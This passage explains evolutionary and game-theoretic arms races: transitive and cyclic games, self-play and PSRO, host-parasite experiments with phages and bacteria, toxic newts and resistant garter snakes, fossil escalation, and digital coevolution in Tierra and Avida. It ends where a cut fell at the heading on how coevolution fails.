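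Besides the stakes, the number of ways each side can improve can also affect who wins a race. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, reviews laboratory contests between bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. The bacteria often win, even though a phage that cannot infect any bacterium around it leaves no descendants. The usual explanation is that bacteria have more ways to improve. A bacterium can become resistant by losing or altering the surface molecule to which the phage attaches, whereas the phage has to gain a new ability. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin estimated that in one small culture vessel a phage mutant able to infect the resistant bacteria would take more than seven years to appear.

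### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors no trait makes a player better overall. The table gives the payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose that shares *r*, *p* and *s* of a population play rock, paper and scissors, and that each share grows at a rate equal to its type's average payoff. The payoffs are *s* − *p* for rock, *r* − *s* for paper and *p* − *r* for scissors. If half the population plays rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, paper's payoff is 0.3 and the other two are negative, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors spreads, then rock, and the cycle repeats.

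The three payoffs always add up to zero, which keeps the product *r* × *p* × *s* constant, at 0.03 in this example. The product would be 1/27 (about 0.037) at equal shares and zero if a type died out, so the population never reaches either state and keeps returning to its starting mixture. This cycle depends on wins and losses being the same size. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the cycle shrinks towards equal shares, and if a loss subtracts more, the cycle widens until each type in turn almost disappears.

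In rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges return because each player's problem depends only on what the others are doing, and they have only three options. Leibo and colleagues add that an agent may carry out a strategy differently each time round. A learner could therefore get better at executing paper while facing the same strategic problem again and again.

### Two models of infection

Competition between hosts and parasites can escalate or cycle, depending on the genetics of infection. In the gene-for-gene model, a host's resistance gene works only if the parasite carries a product that the gene recognises. A parasite that loses or changes that product infects the host, and one that escapes every resistance gene can infect every host. In the matching-alleles model, a parasite infects only the hosts whose genotype it matches, so when it becomes able to infect one type of host, it can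 no longer infect another.

In a gene-for-gene contest with two possible resistance genes, hosts with the first gene spread, then parasites that evade it, then hosts with both genes, and finally parasites that evade both. Each new type can handle a wider range of opponents than the type it replaces, as in arms race dynamics. The contest then stops, with the parasite ahead, unless a new resistance gene appears. Under matching alleles, by contrast, the frequencies of just two types can cycle endlessly without any new types appearing. If most hosts are type A, parasites that match A spread, which favours hosts of type B, then parasites that match B, and then hosts of type A again.

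The first pattern can turn into the second if resistance and evasion leave their carriers with fewer offspring. Once a parasite evades both resistance genes, the genes are useless, and hosts without them leave more offspring. As those hosts spread, evasion becomes useless too, parasites without it spread, and resistance becomes useful again. This is a genetic version of the rise and collapse in the cost model.

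Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, combined the two models in a simulation of phages spreading between bacteria on a 50 by 50 grid. Two genes affected how wide a range of opponents each side could resist or infect, and a third had to match between phage and host. When phages rarely attached to the bacteria they met, the hosts mostly cycled if they stayed in place, but shifted towards an arms race if the simulation reshuffled them at every step. When phages attached twice as readily, the hosts followed an arms race in both cases. The phages accumulated infectivity genes in every setting. Gómez and colleagues suggest that frequent encounters make broad resistance more worthwhile, and they found no conditions in which mixing shifted the hosts away from an arms race. Dennehy reports that phage experiments mostly fit the gene-for-gene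 model, although many organisms probably lie somewhere between the two models.

### Splitting a game in two

Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any two-player game in which both sides have the same options, and one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Let φ(*v*, *w*) be agent *v*'s margin against agent *w*, for example its chance of winning minus one half. Each agent's rating *f*(*v*) is its average margin against all agents, itself included. The transitive part is the difference in ratings, *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). The cyclic part is the remainder, in which every agent's gains and losses average out to zero.

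Suppose that A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent of the time, and A and C are even. Measured from 50 per cent, the margins are 30, 30 and 0 percentage points. Each player's rating is its average margin against all three players, counting 0 against itself, which gives A 10 points, B 0 and C −10. The ratings alone would put A ahead of B by 10 points, B ahead of C by 10 and A ahead of C by 20. The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B by 20, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 20. A and C come out even because A's higher rating cancels C's advantage in the loop.

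This matters for self-play because an agent that trains against its latest version learns only to beat that version. In the transitive part of the game, beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones, but in the cyclic part the agent gains against one opponent what it loses against another.

The split depends on which agents it averages over, and it uses "transitive" in a stricter sense than usual, requiring margins to add up. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show how this stricter meaning can mislead. Suppose that A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time, and B beats C 99 per cent of the time. There is no loop, because A beats both of the others. But B has the highest average margin, so both the Elo system and the split rate B above A, and the split gives a cyclic part of about 16 points.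 A large cyclic part therefore does not prove that players beat one another in a circle.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height is transitive strength, and the width at each height is the amount of cycling among strategies of about that strength. People keep playing a game if practice makes them better, which requires a tall shape, and if it allows many styles that counter one another, which requires a wide middle. The shape narrows at both ends because very few strategies are close to perfect and few lose to everything.

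Part of the case for the top shape is a proof that long games can contain enormous cycles of strategies. A player can use its early moves to signal which strategy it is following. Both players can then look up who is supposed to win in a prearranged table and play accordingly, and the table can contain any cycle. Go leaves enough room for this signalling to contain a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that such strategies are absurd, and nobody would play them. The proof also doesn't show that the game as a whole is shaped like a top.

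To examine the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players per game, mostly with search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players by Nash clustering. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a mixture of strategies that no single strategy beats on average. The strategies in this mixture form the top cluster. Removing them and finding the equilibrium of the rest gives the second cluster, and so on. A large cluster means that players at that level need many strategies to avoid exploitation. In nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the clusters were largest in the middle. But in Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide coins among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top, because stronger players have to mix more allocations.

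Human games give some support. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analysed more than a billion online games and found the most cycling at ratings of 1300 to 1700, which is also where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But Sanjaya and colleagues treated each band of ratings, containing many players, as one strategy, so a loop among three bands does not show that individual styles counter one another.

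Bertrand and colleagues found that results between individual strong online chess players who had played each other more than 80 times were fully transitive, while tournament results in StarCraft II were less clearly so. The chess result fits the spinning top model, which predicts few cycles among strong players, but it cannot test the model's claim about players of middling skill.

### Training against a pool of past rivals

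If cycling comes from training against only the latest opponent, one remedy is to keep the old ones. In fictitious play, each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and keeps its current strategy when there is a tie will next play paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and scissors 15 times. It still cycles through the three moves, but it stays on each one longer. After these 46 plays the pool contains 10 rocks, 15 papers and 21 scissors. The best reply is rock, which earns an average of only 0.13 a game against the pool if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. As the pool grows, the share of each move approaches one third and the gain from the best reply approaches zero.

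Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the training opponents more carefully. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in the pool against every other, and record the results in a table.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of that table.
3. Train a new policy to beat the equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

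Starting from rock, PSRO adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is paper alone, so it next adds scissors. The equilibrium is now one third of each, which nothing beats, so the method stops with three policies.

PSRO always stops in a game with finitely many strategies. No policy already in the pool can beat the pool's equilibrium mixture, so every successful reply is new, and the new ones eventually run out. The method may stop much earlier. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that once the pool's mixtures include an equilibrium of the whole game, no reply can beat that equilibrium, even if the game still contains strategies worth finding.

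Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point on a disc and contests are more decisive near the rim. Three agents near the centre that beat one another in a loop already balance perfectly, so PSRO never finds the more decisive agents further out. They therefore train each policy in the mixture only against opponents it already beats or ties with. This pushes the pool outwards, and in a Blotto game with ten coins and three areas it produced stronger pools than ordinary PSRO. However, it can fill a pool with specialists whose strategies work against only one opponent. That Blotto game has only 66 ways to divide the coins, so no method could keep finding new allocations for long.

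Whether competition cycles also depends on the size of the pool of opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a pool contains an entire Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the pool must belong to a higher cluster. In their simulations, a learner repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a fixed-size pool with the weakest strategy that beat the pool on average. In the games people play, the learner cycled when the pool was small, but above a critical pool size it reached the strongest strategy in almost all of these games. With the chess data of Sanjaya and colleagues, 50 members were enough. The learner cycled at every pool size in the disc game and needed only one opponent in a purely transitive game. Keeping past rivals also reduced cycling among programs evolved for the game Core War.

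### Conditions for continued escalation

A race can keep escalating only if strength is at least partly transitive, because otherwise competitors can't become stronger overall. Memory of past rivals helps a learner get through the levels where styles counter one another, but it can't create an overall ranking of strength in a game that has none, such as the disc game. If the spinning-top model is right, learners need the largest pools of opponents at middle skill levels, and a program that starts out strong, for example by imitating human experts, can manage with a smaller pool.

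For escalation to continue, the trait's cost must also be zero or keep falling. In the cost model, a low but fixed cost either raises the level at which escalation stops or leads to a collapse. Self-play comes closer to meeting this condition than evolution does, because its reward usually depends only on winning, so a more elaborate policy carries no penalty in itself. However, the designers still pay for the computing and limit the size of the agent's network.

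An arms race needs a large strategy space to last, but the number of strategies is a poor guide to how long it can continue. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, yet children learn to play it perfectly. The length of a race depends more on how many levels of skill separate a beginner from perfect play. Chess and Go have enough levels that self-play was still finding new ideas after programs had passed the best humans, but their rules limit the number of levels. To continue past that limit, a race needs a source of new moves, such as the mutations that create new resistance genes in races between hosts and parasites.

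## Arms races in the field, in fossils and in laboratory microbes

An evolutionary arms race can escalate, cycle, stall or end with one side winning. It is hard to tell which is happening from contests between rivals of the same period, because two sides that improve at the same pace stay evenly matched. Biologists have to test each side against opponents from other times, much as researchers test a self-play program against its earlier versions.

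### The time-shift test

In a time-shift test, biologists store samples of a host and its parasite, usually in a freezer, as the two populations evolve. They later expose hosts from one date to parasites from earlier dates, the same date and later dates. In some species, seeds, eggs or spores that lie dormant for years can serve as the samples.

In an arms race, hosts resist past parasites best and future parasites worst, because future parasites have had time to evolve ways around the hosts' defences. Parasites likewise infect past hosts best. Under fluctuating selection, parasites do best against hosts from the recent past and lose the ability to infect older ones. Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015) explain in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* that an arms race requires both sides to respond. When a parasitic yeast spreads among the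 water flea *Daphnia dentifera*, the fleas in some lakes evolve greater resistance. The yeast is equally infective in every lake and has not responded to selection in the laboratory, so the two species are not in an arms race.

The choice of dates can make a cycle look like an arms race. Suppose that hosts come in two types, that each parasite can infect only one of them, and that the share of each host type swings smoothly between 10 and 90 per cent over a cycle of 20 generations. The shares of the matching parasites follow the same cycle five generations later. Averaged over the cycle, parasites infect 50 per cent of hosts from their own date, 66 per cent of hosts from five generations earlier and 34 per cent of hosts from five generations later. An arms race would also produce the highest infection rate in past hosts and the lowest in future hosts. Testing the parasites on hosts from 15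 generations earlier would reveal the cycle, because they infect only 34 per cent of them. A test that compared only dates exactly 20 generations apart would find no change.

Penczykowski and colleagues therefore recommend testing several dates across the period in which coevolution is likely. Even then, a test that finds only escalation cannot rule out a slower cycle that would be visible only in a longer record.

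### Toxic newts and resistant snakes

Large animals breed too slowly for biologists to study an arms race by freezing successive generations, so they compare populations in different places, hoping that these have reached different stages of the same race. The best-known case involves newts of the genus *Taricha* in western North America and the common garter snake, which eats them. The newts' skin contains tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, the pores that nerve and muscle cells need to pass on signals. A newt can carry up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people.

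Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two species at 28 places along more than 2,000 kilometres, from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and combined the results with earlier tests on 2,449 snakes. In those tests, researchers timed each snake as it crawled, before and after injecting it with toxin. A population's resistance is the dose that halves its snakes' speed.

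Average toxin per newt ranged from undetectable to 4.69 milligrams, and snakes tended to be more resistant where newts were more toxic (a rank correlation of 0.71). This looks as if the two sides have kept pace in an arms race. Hanifin and colleagues then asked whether the animals at each place could still exert selection on each other. If a snake can eat even the most toxic local newt and still crawl at more than 85 per cent of its normal speed, every snake can eat every newt, and a slightly more toxic newt gains nothing. If a meal cuts the snake's speed below 15 per cent of normal, every newt escapes. Differences in toxin and resistance affect survival only between those limits.

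The snakes were ahead in all ten of the 28 places that fell outside the limits. In six, the newts had little or no toxin and the snakes had about as much resistance as the group's ancestors. The race may never have started, or it may have ended long ago, with both sides losing traits they no longer needed. The other four, in the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada, had moderately to highly toxic newts and the most resistant snakes known. Both sides had escalated before the snakes won, at least for now.

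The snakes may have needed only one change to win. At Willow Creek in California, their extreme resistance comes from a single amino acid substitution in the sodium channel of their muscles. The newts at these four places had not obviously reached a physical limit on toxicity, since those at Benton in Oregon were far more toxic. The life-dinner principle predicts that prey should usually be ahead, but a newt that can kill its attacker may reverse the stakes.

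Resistant snakes crawl more slowly. *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels* traces a drawback of resistance to the channel that the toxin blocks. Many mutations can stop the toxin from blocking the channel, but relatively few of them leave it working well enough, which limits the ways snakes can evolve resistance. *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability* notes that snakes in California and in the Pacific Northwest evolved resistance independently through similar changes to the same channel.

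Similar geographic patterns in two species' traits are weaker evidence of an arms race than they seem. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) sampled 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine places in Washington and Oregon, and compared each trait with differences across the whole genome, which mostly reflect ancestry and migration. Snake resistance followed the local newts' toxin much more closely than ancestry would predict. However, the relatedness of the newt populations predicted their toxin better than the environment or the snakes did. The study is therefore good evidence that newts select for resistance in snakes, but weaker evidence that snakes drive the newts' toxin.

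Comparing populations from different places can also misidentify which side is ahead. Penczykowski and colleagues describe an experiment with bacteria and phages in containers of soil. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from their own container, which suggested that the phages were ahead. But a time-shift test on the same populations showed that the bacteria were adapting faster.

### Parasites from pond mud and chestnut leaves

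Another species of water flea, *Daphnia magna*, and a bacterium that infects it both leave dormant stages that survive in the mud. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) describe reviving both species from successive layers and running a time-shift test on fleas that had lived years apart. The parasites infected fleas from their own layer better than fleas from older or younger layers.

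This does not fit an arms race, in which parasites should do best against the oldest hosts. A simple cycle doesn't quite predict it either, because parasites usually need time to catch up with their hosts. Decaestecker and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which the layers are too far apart in time to capture each step of a fast cycle. If one layer covers much of a cycle, it contains both the parasites and the recent hosts they infect best.

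According to National Geographic's *Mud time capsules show evolutionary arms race between host and parasite*, the parasites did not become better at infecting fleas over time, but successful infections became more harmful. The parasites produced more spores, and infected fleas had fewer offspring. Infectivity seems to have cycled while the harm from infection escalated, so whether this race escalated depends on which trait is measured.

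Britt Koskella's work on horse chestnut trees in Britain shows a cycle in finer detail. The leaves carry many kinds of bacteria and phages, and *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* reports that she collected phages from eight trees every month for six months. The bacteria were, on average, most resistant to phages from a month earlier and least resistant to phages from a month later. An arms race gives the same result, so with this comparison alone the wild populations would have looked much like laboratory ones. But when Koskella looked further back, the phages were most infective to bacteria from one or two months earlier and less infective to those from four months earlier.

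The phages' advantage over recent bacteria applied only to bacteria from the same tree, although the trees were only 25 to 450 metres apart. Adapting to one tree's bacteria had not made the phages better at infecting bacteria in general. Wind, rain and insects can also carry microbes onto leaves, so some of the change from month to month may come from new arrivals replacing residents.

### Shells and shell-breakers

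Fossils cover far longer periods. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who worked mainly on marine snails, proposed the escalation hypothesis, which holds that enemies have grown more dangerous over the history of life and their victims better defended. Crabs and fish that crush shells, and snails that drill through them, spread during the Mesozoic era, about 252 to 66 million years ago. Thick shells, spines and narrow openings also became more common. Drill holes and healed breaks in fossil shells directly record some of the attacks.

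Vermeij's hypothesis does not require the two-way feedback of an arms race, because snails would evolve stronger shells even if crabs never evolved in response to snails. Crabs may evolve stronger claws because of rival crabs or the fish that eat them, and snails then have to cope with those claws.

The evidence is open to dispute. A rise in healed breaks may mean that predators attacked more often, or that more of their victims survived. In 2006 Joshua Madin and colleagues used a global collection of fossils of seafloor invertebrates to test whether the rise of carnivores was associated with the rise of prey that could move or burrow. Both groups had become more common, but the associations between these trends were either statistically insignificant or could be explained by differences in how well fossils are preserved. They found no evidence that escalation drives ecological change worldwide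 over millions of years. Their test measured how common broad groups were, so it could miss a snail lineage that thickened its shell without changing its way of life.

The hypothesis also predicts that mass extinctions partly reset escalation. Heavy shells and venom take a lot of resources to produce, and species with fewer such adaptations should be more likely to survive. If so, mass extinctions have repeatedly removed some of the most heavily armed marine species. Palaeontologists cannot use a time-shift test to measure how much each side had gained, because they cannot expose prey from one period to predators from another.

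### Why the early laboratory races were short

Biologists can follow bacteria and phages through hundreds of generations in months and freeze samples from every stage. In early experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* and various phages, however, coevolution lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles, according to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014). In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then evolve a way around it, so half a cycle means that the phages never did. In every case, the bacteria eventually evolved resistance that the phages could not overcome.

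The phages often survived in the flask anyway, which could be mistaken for a continuing arms race. Dennehy argues that some vulnerable bacteria were probably protected by films on the vessel walls and sustained a small phage population. When Stephanie Schrag and John Mittler prevented the films by moving the culture to fresh vessels, the phages died out.

Lenski and Levin attributed the phages' defeats to bacteria having more ways to improve. Later experiments suggest that phages can sometimes overcome this disadvantage. Dennehy describes a six-month experiment with the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus* in which the two sides went through at least four rounds of adaptation and counter-adaptation. By the end there were 4 to 13 new types of phage, distinguished by which bacteria they could infect, and 4 to 11 new types of resistance.

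Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that the organisms in the early experiments were poor competitors from the start. The *E. coli* strain had a long history in laboratories and had known defects in a surface molecule that many phages attach to. The phages had grown on that one strain for so long that they may have become too specialised to adapt. The bacteria that sustained longer races, including a strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from a sugar beet leaf, had come from the wild more recently.

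### The long *Pseudomonas* race

Most of the evidence for long arms races comes from that strain and a phage called Φ2. In a typical experiment, researchers grow the two together in nutrient broth and move 1 per cent of the culture to fresh broth every two days, which allows about 7.5 bacterial generations per transfer. To measure resistance, they streak bacterial colonies across a line of phage on a plate and look for places where growth stops.

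Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey ran the pioneering time-shift test on this pair in 2002. They started with a single clone of each organism, so all later differences had to arise by mutation. The bacteria were most resistant to the ancestral phage and least resistant to phages from 15 generations later. Over time, the bacteria also came to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria. By the test's standard, these results show escalation.

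In 2011 Alex Hall and colleagues reported that the arms race gave way to fluctuating selection in populations that had evolved for about 450 bacterial generations, or some four months. For the first 200 to 250 generations, one new resistance mutation after another took over the bacterial population, and phage mutations that restored infectivity followed. Then the ranges of resistance and infectivity stopped widening, and the populations moved back and forth among types that resisted or infected different sets of opponents.

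Dennehy notes that some populations contained phages able to infect every bacterium in the test and bacteria able to resist every phage, which suggests the race didn't stall because both sides ran out of useful mutations. Hall and colleagues attributed the levelling-off to the mutations' harmful side effects. Resistance mutations damage molecules on the bacterial surface that have other functions, and phages that can infect a broad range of bacteria seem to grow more slowly.

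The escalating phase may be less cumulative than it looks. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes "leapfrog" dynamics, in which resistance and infectivity keep broadening but the new leaders do not descend from the previous ones. Instead, an older lineage that has survived at low numbers acquires a better combination of mutations and overtakes the current leader. Measurements of range alone would miss this change of lineage and show steady progress.

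### What moves a race between patterns

The same bacterium and phage can escalate in an arms race in one setting and cycle without escalating in another. Gómez and colleagues tested whether the difference depends on how often the two meet. They put the pair into trays of 100 grams of compost, which they either left alone or stirred once a day. In a third treatment, they continuously shook the pair in glass bottles of soil and water. Six populations in each treatment evolved with phages for about two weeks, and six more evolved without them as controls.

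In the trays, stirred or not, bacteria from day 9 resisted phages from their own date better than phages from earlier or later dates, which indicates fluctuating selection. In the shaken bottles, resistance and infectivity both rose steadily. Bacteria that had evolved without phages had no detectable resistance, so contact with phages must have caused it. The result agrees with the researchers' simulation. But besides being shaken, the bottles were two degrees warmer than the trays, and half of each culture went into fresh soil and water about every five days.

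Adding nutrient broth to the compost did not have the same effect. It raised bacterial density but lowered phage density, and coevolution kept cycling. In broth alone, by contrast, a richer medium speeds up the race and widens the ranges that evolve.

Alternating between rich and poor broth can also slow an arms race. Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013), in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, kept populations for 16 transfers, about 120 generations. Some switched between full-strength and one-tenth-strength broth at every transfer, others switched every two or four transfers, and the rest stayed at the average strength. Resistance evolved more slowly when the broth changed at every transfer than when it changed every four transfers or stayed constant. Populations whose broth changed at every transfer also ended with the narrowest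 resistance, although that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

To see why, Harrison and colleagues timed how long a beneficial mutation takes to spread. They mixed roughly equal numbers of ordinary bacteria and marked bacteria that turn blue on treated plates, then waited for one colour to take over as the mutation's carriers multiplied. This took 3.5 transfers on average in rich broth with phages, but in poor broth neither colour took over within ten transfers. When a spell of rich broth lasts only one or two transfers, new defence mutations still arise, but conditions change before they can spread. A spell of four transfers is just long enough.

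Adding a second opponent can stall one side of an arms race. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, grew *P. fluorescens* for 12 days with one of two nearly identical phages or with both, using 12 populations for each treatment. With a single phage, bacterial resistance and phage infectivity both increased. With both phages, the bacteria gained resistance by day 4 and then stopped improving, while the phages kept getting more infective. One likely reason is that a mutation effective against one phage often fails against the other. Even so, about 91 per cent of bacteria in the mixed populations resisted the phages around them over the whole experiment, and 12 days was too short to tell whether the phages would eventually have overcome that resistance.

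The type of coevolution also depends on what the phage attaches to. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes an experiment in which *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* coevolved with six different phages. Phages that attached to outer-membrane molecules produced arms races, while those that attached to pili, the thin hairs that the bacteria use to move, produced fluctuating selection. Bacteria can escape pili-attaching phages by growing fewer pili, but they then move poorly, so the defence is worth keeping only while those phages are common.

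### New abilities or more of the same

Most of these races produced more of something that already existed. *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts* dates the origin of low-level toxicity in the newts' wider group to about 30 million years ago, and the race with garter snakes built on that toxicity. The snakes altered a channel they already had. In the long *Pseudomonas* race, each side changed the range of opponents it could deal with, but neither acquired a new way of living.

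The strongest laboratory candidate for a new ability comes from a phage called lambda. It normally enters *E. coli* by attaching to a surface protein, LamB, and the bacteria can resist by making much less LamB. In recent experiments, the phage evolved to attach to a different protein, OmpF, which it had no history of using. The bacteria responded by evolving changes in OmpF or in the proteins that carry the phage's DNA through the inner membrane.

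The order of events complicates the argument that arms races produce novelty. Koskella and Brockhurst point out that the extensive arms race between lambda and *E. coli* occurred only after the phage had acquired its new target. Bacterial resistance created the pressure for that innovation, which then made the long race possible. They suggest that extensive races may be common mainly when a phage and a bacterium, or a phage and a surface molecule, are new to each other. On that view, a race slows as the pairing becomes older and restarts when a new point of attack appears.

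Bacteria in nature have very different kinds of defence against phages. Some cut up foreign DNA with enzymes, and some infected cells kill themselves before the phage can spread. Many bacteria have CRISPR, which stores fragments of a phage's DNA and uses them to recognise the phage later. Phages can counter several of these defences, for example with a protein that disables one of the bacterial toxins. Conflict between bacteria and phages is the obvious explanation for these new mechanisms, but nobody observed them evolving.

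CRISPR also keeps a record of past opponents, and a similar record helps prevent cycling in self-play programs. Koskella and Brockhurst describe a one-week experiment with *Streptococcus thermophilus* in which every bacterium had acquired at least one DNA fragment matching the phage. In a 15-day follow-up, the most common fragment kept changing. Phages can escape recognition by altering the matching stretch of their DNA, so the record goes out of date.

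The laboratory races produced no defence system that differed from earlier ones as much as CRISPR differs from a changed surface molecule. The long *Pseudomonas* experiments lasted about four months, and the races had levelled off by then. Fossils cover enough time for such novelties to appear, but they rarely show whether a rival caused them.

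## Coevolution experiments in computers

Programs that copy themselves or compete can evolve much faster than bacteria, and researchers can save every ancestor. To test whether it matters that the two sides respond to each other, researchers can also replay one side's evolution against a rival that did not influence it.

### Early experiments

Daniel Hillis, who worked at the computer maker Thinking Machines, used coevolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network puts numbers in order through a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Networks with fewer steps are better. People had cut the best known design for 16 numbers from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations and scored each network by how many test cases it sorted (*Co-Evolving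 Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, 1990). The best one had 65 steps. After the first few generations, almost every network passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer distinguished the better networks. The populations also split into neighbouring groups, each built around one design, and then usually stopped improving.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases and scored a point for every case that the network at the same grid location failed to sort. When an imperfect design became common, tests that exposed its flaw spread, which gave rarer designs an advantage. These runs did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network needed 61 steps, one more than the record.

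It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the tests adapting. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and from place to place without letting them evolve, but he described only the coevolving version in detail. He gave every network the 32 opening steps that most of the best designs share, and his encoding allowed no network shorter than 60 steps, so the race had a fixed end.

In Tierra, a system that the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for processing time. The ancestor was 80 bytes long. Parasitism evolved without anyone designing it, as the programs became simpler. *Evolving Parallel Computation* reports that much smaller programs appeared, which reproduced by running their neighbours' code. Programs received roughly equal processing time, so shorter ones reproduced faster, and some that needed no neighbour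 eventually shrank to 22 bytes.

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 had jointed bodies and control circuits that evolved together. Two creatures at a time competed for eight seconds to control a cube. Some covered the cube, some pushed the opponent away, and one walked away with it. In some runs the lead changed many times as each side evolved a counter to the other's strategy, while in others one side stayed ahead. Sims had no overall measure of success and judged the results by eye. Most of his creatures did the same thing whatever the opponent did, so the variety was mainly between creatures rather than within any one creature's behavior.

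### Digital hosts and parasites

Avida, the system in which small programs compete to copy themselves, allows a more controlled test. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) asked whether parasites make their hosts more complex. A host had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to obtain the resource it needed to reproduce, and harder functions earned no extra reward. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so they measured a function's complexity by the minimum number of NANDs it requires. NOT requires one, while EQU, which checks whether two inputs are equal, requires five. The shortest program for EQU has nearly 20 instructions that must work together.

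A parasite could infect a host if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processing time. A host could escape by switching to a function that the parasites around it lacked.

Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, for about 8,000 generations at the ancestral rate. All began with hosts that could perform only NOT. They measured a population's complexity as the number of NANDs in each host's most complex function, averaged over hosts. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. Complexity rose slightly even without parasites, because the hosts began with the minimum complexity they needed to live, so random change could only increase it.

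Three further treatments show what the parasites contributed. In one, Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through. In another, the hosts faced the varied parasites from the midpoint of an earlier run, and these parasites could reproduce but not evolve. In the last, the mixture of parasites changed as it had in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did. For each treatment, the table gives the percentage chance, calculated from the published rank tests, that a randomly chosen host population ended up more complex than one that never met a parasite. A figure of 50 would mean no difference.

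| Parasites | Chance of greater complexity than hosts without parasites (%) |
|---|---|
| Coevolving throughout | 92 |
| Removed halfway | 68 |
| Frozen | about 68 |
| Replayed from an earlier run | about 62 |

Parasites that could not respond still helped, but much less than parasites that could. Extinction may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replayed runs, which removed the pressure on hosts to change, while only 12 of the original coevolving runs lost their parasites.

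Zaman and colleagues argue that an escalating arms race alone does not explain why hosts evolved complex functions. A complex function such as EQU gives no protection in itself, because a parasite that performs it can infect a host that performs it. The two sides could have alternated between two simple functions forever, but parasites kept their old abilities. Many performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. A host that went back to an abandoned function would still meet parasites able to infect it, so hosts had to find unused functions, which were increasingly complex.

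To test whether the populations mattered, Zaman and colleagues removed them and kept only the chain of adaptations. They picked one host mutant that resisted the parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Complexity ended up no higher than in hosts that had evolved alone. The 50 rounds were an arms race by most definitions, but they did not add complexity without a varied population that preserved old abilities.

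Coevolution kept host complexity higher than it would otherwise have been, but did not keep raising it. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that performed EQU, complexity dropped quickly as hosts escaped parasites by switching to simpler functions, then settled at about the level reached in runs that began with NOT. The environment offered only nine functions, so no host could score above five for complexity.

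The most general gain was in how the hosts mutated. Single mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites, and they were still more common when Zaman and colleagues compared hosts that performed identical functions. Such a mutation can let a host escape a parasite in one step. The tendency to mutate this way is closer to a transferable ability than EQU is, although nobody tested these hosts against a different kind of threat.

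Lenski and colleagues had earlier evolved EQU in 23 of 50 Avida populations by rewarding the eight simpler functions according to their difficulty. The set-ups differ too much to rank the two methods, but populations with parasites came fairly close to that rate without anyone setting rewards for the simpler functions.

### How coevolution fails

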